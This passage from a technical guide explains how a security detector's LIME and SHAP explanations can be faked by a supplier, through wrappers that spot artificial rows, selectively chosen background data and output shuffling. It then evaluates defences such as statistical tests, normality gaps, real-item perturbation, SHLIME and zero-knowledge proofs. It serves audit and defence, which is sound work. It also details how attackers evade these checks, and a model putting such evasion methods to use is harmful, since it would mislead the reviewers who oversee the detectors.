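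Explaining 200 alerts with each of 19 backgrounds requires 3,800 explanations, or about two hours of computing at two seconds each. Collecting representative items will probably take longer. An attacker who controls only the background data has no good way to evade this test, but one who controls the model can wrap or retrain it instead.

Sometimes privacy rules prevent the reviewer from getting rows of her own, as in the audit that Laberge and colleagues describe. If she has the scores of all the company's items, she can still test whether the scores in the company's sample look like a random draw. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions of scores. The Wald test compares averages:

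z = (average score of the sample − average score of all items) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of rows in the sample. In the earlier example, an insider replaced half the background with young domains, which raised its average score from 0.10 to 0.25. With 100 rows and a standard deviation of 0.20, z is 7.5. Laberge and colleagues run four tests in all and allow a total false-alarm rate of 5%, which puts the limit for z at about 2.5.

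The attack they designed passes these tests because the company runs them first. For each way of weighting the rows, the company draws 100 samples and rejects the weighting if the tests flag too many. Mia and Pritom report that only two attacks in their study have a reliable proposed defence. Selective background data is one of them, but its defence works only against careless selection.

Comparing features as well as scores makes it harder for an attacker to select rows without being noticed. In Mia and Pritom's shop data, 52% of the shops have a young domain, so a random sample of 100 will usually contain between 42 and 62 of them. A sample with 75 would be suspicious even if its scores looked normal. An informed attacker could also match the share of young domains, but each additional feature to match leaves fewer rows to choose from.

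### Compare the answers on real and artificial rows

A wrapper sends the explanation method's artificial rows to a harmless model, whose verdicts may not fit those on similar real items. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* turns this into a test. For each row, a program finds the nearest real items and computes

normality = distance to items with the other verdict / (distance to items with the other verdict + distance to items with the same verdict).

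Suppose the detector flags a row whose flagged neighbours are at a distance of 1 and whose unflagged neighbours are at a distance of 3. The row's normality is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. If the detector had not flagged the row, its normality would be 0.25. The program then, in effect, subtracts the average normality of the artificial rows from that of the real rows. A large gap suggests that the detector treats artificial rows differently.

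The test used records of reoffending, credit and crime, with three honest classifiers and five that had a wrapper:

| Artificial rows from | Gap, honest classifiers | Gap, classifiers with a wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

A suitable cut-off therefore separates all the wrappers from all the honest classifiers, but for LIME it must lie between 0.11 and 0.12. A reviewer would not know this value in advance, but could train an honest detector on similar data and use its gap for comparison. However, an honest detector can also behave strangely on rows unlike its training data. The classifiers in the experiment were simple rules, so a large tree ensemble may produce different gaps.

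The results stabilized at about 1,000 artificial rows per item. Testing 100 items would therefore take 100,000 queries, or about five and a half hours on a detector that takes 200 milliseconds per query. The test uses only the detector's verdicts, so it also works on detectors that don't reveal their scores.

An attacker who knew about the test could use the harmless model for only some artificial rows, or pick a harmless model that usually agrees with the real one. The experiment included neither tactic. The test is also not designed to catch selectively chosen background data, which leaves the detector's answers unchanged.

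### Query only rows that could exist

Based on the valid-query theorem, the reviewer can defend against wrappers by letting the explanation method query only valid rows. She repairs the impossible rows as described earlier and recomputes the explanations. It is a bad sign if a feature's share then rises from almost nothing to first place. The repair adds a second or two to each LIME explanation, and someone who knows the data has to write the repair rules.

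An attacker can respond by treating possible but unusual rows as artificial. El-Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish between rows that obey the written rules, rows that also resemble observed data, and rows that come from an actual recording or file. Their experiments enforce only the written rules. A connection that sends one packet and stays open for a day might obey them all, but a wrapper could still flag it as unusual.

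Several research groups have changed how the explanation methods make up their rows. The survey describes four such defences against the wrapper:

- Neighbourhood SHAP takes its background values from items close to the one it explains.
- Constrained LIME lets the user rule out certain changes.
- Focused sampling uses programs that generate realistic data, and works with both LIME and SHAP.
- Knockoffs replace unknown features with artificial values that preserve the relationships between columns.

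All four reduced the wrapper's effect, mostly in tests on data about people, but they have drawbacks. According to *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, constrained LIME needs expert-written rules and data in discrete categories, and it is unclear whether neighbourhood SHAP keeps the mathematical properties of ordinary SHAP. The paper's own defence discards artificial rows with low normality and draws new ones. On the reoffending data, one wrapper lowered LIME's agreement with the features the classifier really used from 0.31 to 0.10, and this defence restored it to 0.31.

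An informed attacker would retrain the wrapper on the more realistic rows, but the detector could then lose accuracy. In that experiment, wrappers distinguished LIME's artificial rows from real ones with 99% accuracy, but SHAP's more realistic rows with only 71% to 85%. In the worst case for SHAP, the classifier with the wrapper gave the original verdict on only 83% of real items. A supplier would struggle to sell a detector that had lost that much accuracy.

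### Change real items and watch the score

The reviewer can also test the detector without an explanation method. She changes one property of a real item, has the detector score the new version, and compares the result with the explanation. For a website, she can put the same page on a new domain and on an old one that her company owns. For an intrusion, she can repeat a harmless test attack with different timing.

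This can expose a wrapper, selective background data or an explanation computed from a different model, because none of these changes the detector's scores on real items. In the earlier example, the wrapper reduced the young domain's SHAP share to 0.017. If a real copy of that page on an older domain scored 0.30 instead of 0.90, the low share would be hard to defend. The score need not change by exactly the SHAP share, since features interact. The explanations are suspect if a feature they rank near the bottom repeatedly changes the score by a large amount.

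She should record verdicts as well as scores, because a small change in score can change the verdict. In the earlier example of a model retrained to fool LIME, a drop from 0.90 to 0.79 removed the alert.

Output shuffling swaps scores between neighbours in a list, so detecting it requires a different version of the test. The reviewer submits the same item alone and then in several different batches. An ordinary detector gives the item the same score each time. The supplier could evade this test by comparing each item with a stored list of earlier ones.

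Preparing realistic items takes longer than altering rows, and a changed malware sample must still run, so the reviewer may manage only a few dozen items per important feature. A supplier that hosts the detector could also recognise her test account and behave honestly only towards it, so she should mix the test items into ordinary traffic.

### Compare several explanation methods

An attack on one explanation method may leave another unaffected, so the reviewer can run several that work differently, such as TreeSHAP on the model file, LIME, and a search for counterfactuals. Explanations often disagree even when nobody has tampered with them, so disagreement alone is not evidence of tampering. A more specific warning sign is one method giving almost no weight to a feature that the others consistently rank first.

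Agreement between explanation methods does not prove that their explanations can be trusted. Mia and Pritom list using several methods as the defence against output shuffling, but when they applied KernelSHAP and LIME to the shuffled model, the results were similar to the original SHAP method's. An informed attacker can also train a model to fool several methods at once, as Noppel did.

*SHLIME* combines LIME and SHAP by multiplying each feature's LIME value by its SHAP value. The experiments varied how well the wrapper recognised artificial rows, measured by its F1 score. LIME withstood the wrapper up to an F1 score of about 0.7 and was easy to fool above 0.8. SHAP began to fail at about 0.45, but gradually. The accuracy of SHLIME's explanations stayed above 0.8 until the wrapper's F1 score reached about 0.75, then declined gradually.

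SHLIME multiplies a feature's SHAP and LIME values, so it cannot recover a feature that both methods have missed. In the three-feature example, the wrapper reduces the young domain's SHAP value to 0.017 and its LIME value to 0.022. Their product is 0.0004, against 0.216 for the login form, so SHLIME would hide the young domain even more thoroughly. Multiplying two negative values would also give a positive one, so a feature that lowered the score could appear to have raised it. The SHLIME paper used wrappers built for LIME and for SHAP, and says that a fair comparison would need one built for SHLIME.

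### Prove that the explanation came from the stated model

Suppliers often refuse to hand over a model because it is a trade secret. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, address this with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. It works as follows:

1. The supplier publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of model weights without revealing them. It can commit to LIME's settings in the same way.
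2. The customer sends an item and a random number. The supplier's program combines this number with one the supplier committed to earlier and uses the result to generate LIME's altered copies, so neither side can choose them.
3. The supplier returns the verdict, the explanation and a proof. The proof covers the altered copies, the model's answers and the fit of the linear model.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

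With standard LIME and small neural networks (two layers of 16 units), making a proof took up to 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. Each proof was at most 13 kilobytes and took at most 0.12 seconds to check. A variant that starts from the nearest row with the opposite verdict, to avoid empty explanations, took 4.85 minutes. The forests in the study had only five or six trees. Security detectors often have hundreds, so their proofs would probably take much longer. Even at the average of 1.17 minutes for standard LIME, proofs for the 10,098 daily alerts in the earlier example would take 197 hours of server time. A customer might therefore request them only for a random sample and for alerts that could lead to a takedown.

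The proof prevents the supplier from explaining a different model or running LIME incorrectly. Even a supplier that knows the protocol and departs from it in any way has only a negligible chance of cheating successfully. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that the proof cannot detect whether the supplier trained the model to mislead LIME before committing to it. A correct LIME calculation can also use impossible rows, so a valid proof does not guarantee a faithful explanation.

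*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a way to prove, with less computation, that an answer came from the committed model. The proof covers only the detector's output, so the reviewer would still have to compute the explanation herself.

### Use explanations to flag altered traffic

The tests so far check for tampering by people who control the model or the reference data. An attacker who controls only the network traffic can alter it to evade the detector, but the explanation may reveal the change. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting*, Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025) treat the list of SHAP values for a connection as a fingerprint. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on fingerprints of unaltered malicious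 traffic. If it reconstructs a new fingerprint badly, the system flags the connection as altered.

The system wrongly flagged 45 of 10,000 unaltered rows. Of 10,000 rows altered by each attack, it missed 52 for FGSM, none for PGD, and 96 for DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that reverses a verdict. A comparison model trained on altered examples missed 1,023 for FGSM, 790 for PGD, and 3,351 for DeepFool.

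These results probably overstate how well the method would work in practice. If 100 in a million connections were altered, a false-alarm rate of 0.45% would produce about 4,500 false alarms alongside some 100 real ones. The rate could be higher on benign traffic, because the autoencoder learned from malicious traffic. The data also come from CICIoT2023, and Tolay found that more than half the rows in that dataset were duplicates. For each of the 39 features, the paper gives the same average SHAP value for FGSM as for DeepFool, which looks like an error.

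The attacks could produce impossible traffic, which alone may have made some altered rows easy to spot. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues repaired altered rows in their own data to obey the protocol rules, FGSM's success rate fell from 63.7% to 51.5% and PGD's from 74.6% to 58.8%. A rule check would therefore help, but many evasions would still pass it.

Sharma and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector, but the attacks did not try to fool the autoencoder. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder would look for a change that evades the detector and keeps the fingerprint familiar. The method also cannot show that an explanation is false, because it assumes that the SHAP values are correct.

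### Which defences have faced an informed attacker

| Defence | Did the tests include an attacker who knew it? |
|---|---|
| Statistical tests of the supplier's background rows | Yes, and the attacker passed them |
| Comparing real and artificial rows | No |
| Restricting queries to rule-abiding rows | No, but the theorem covers any wrapper that changes only answers on invalid rows |
| SHLIME | No |
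| SHAP fingerprints | The attacker knew the detector but did not target the fingerprint check |
| Cryptographic proof of a LIME explanation | A mathematical guarantee covers dishonest computation, but not a model trained to mislead |

Researchers tested only one of these defences directly against an informed attacker, and it failed, so good results for the others may not last once attackers adapt. Tests that use rows the reviewer draws herself, or changes she makes to real items, seem the best basis for approval, because a supplier who wants to defeat them has to predict what she will do.

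### The procedure applied to the shoe shop

Suppose the detector gives the invented shoe shop its score of 0.93, but the supplier's explanation assigns only +0.03 to the domain age and most of the score to the Facebook link. The reviewer finds this odd for a domain that is 41 days old.

The hashes match, so nobody has changed the files since delivery. She draws her own background rows, and the share of domain age stays at about +0.03, so selective background data is an unlikely cause. Next she compares real and artificial rows and finds a gap of 0.21, compared with 0.01 for an honest detector she trained herself. When she repeats the explanation with only possible rows, the share of domain age rises to +0.31. Finally, she puts a copy of the shop's page on a four-year-old domain, and the score falls to 0.60.

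These invented results suggest either a wrapper or a detector that behaves erratically on impossible rows. She can reject the explanations without knowing which it is. The score of 0.93 may still be useful, so the company could use the detector with explanations that she computes from possible rows. But if the supplier cannot explain the gap, she also has reason to doubt its other claims about the detector.

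### Rules for the analyst

Approval tests cover a sample of items at one time, so analysts still need to treat each explanation with some caution. Mia and Pritom give the takedown of a flagged website as an example of a decision that needs a robust explanation. The following rules limit the damage if the explanation is wrong:

1. **Confirm the named features in the raw evidence.** For the shoe shop, the analyst looks up the registration date and follows the Facebook link. This can expose an error in the row, but not a feature that someone has hidden, so she also checks a few fixed things for every shop, such as the registration record, contact details and customer complaints.
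2. **Prefer reversible actions when only the explanation supports the alert.** The analyst can block the shop for the company's own staff and lift the block the next day. A request to suspend the domain should wait for independent evidence, such as a customer who paid and received nothing.
3. **Do not close an alert just because the listed reasons look harmless.** An attacker who cannot lower the score may want exactly this response. If the other evidence is unclear, the analyst can keep the case open and check the shop again.
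4. **Report explanations that contradict the evidence.** If the explanation cites a missing phone number and the page shows one, the analyst saves the page, the row, the explanation and the model version, and sends them to the reviewer.

Most such contradictions will probably come from ordinary errors in reading the page. If several reports concern the same feature and the row is correct each time, the reviewer should repeat the tests for that feature, starting with the hashes.
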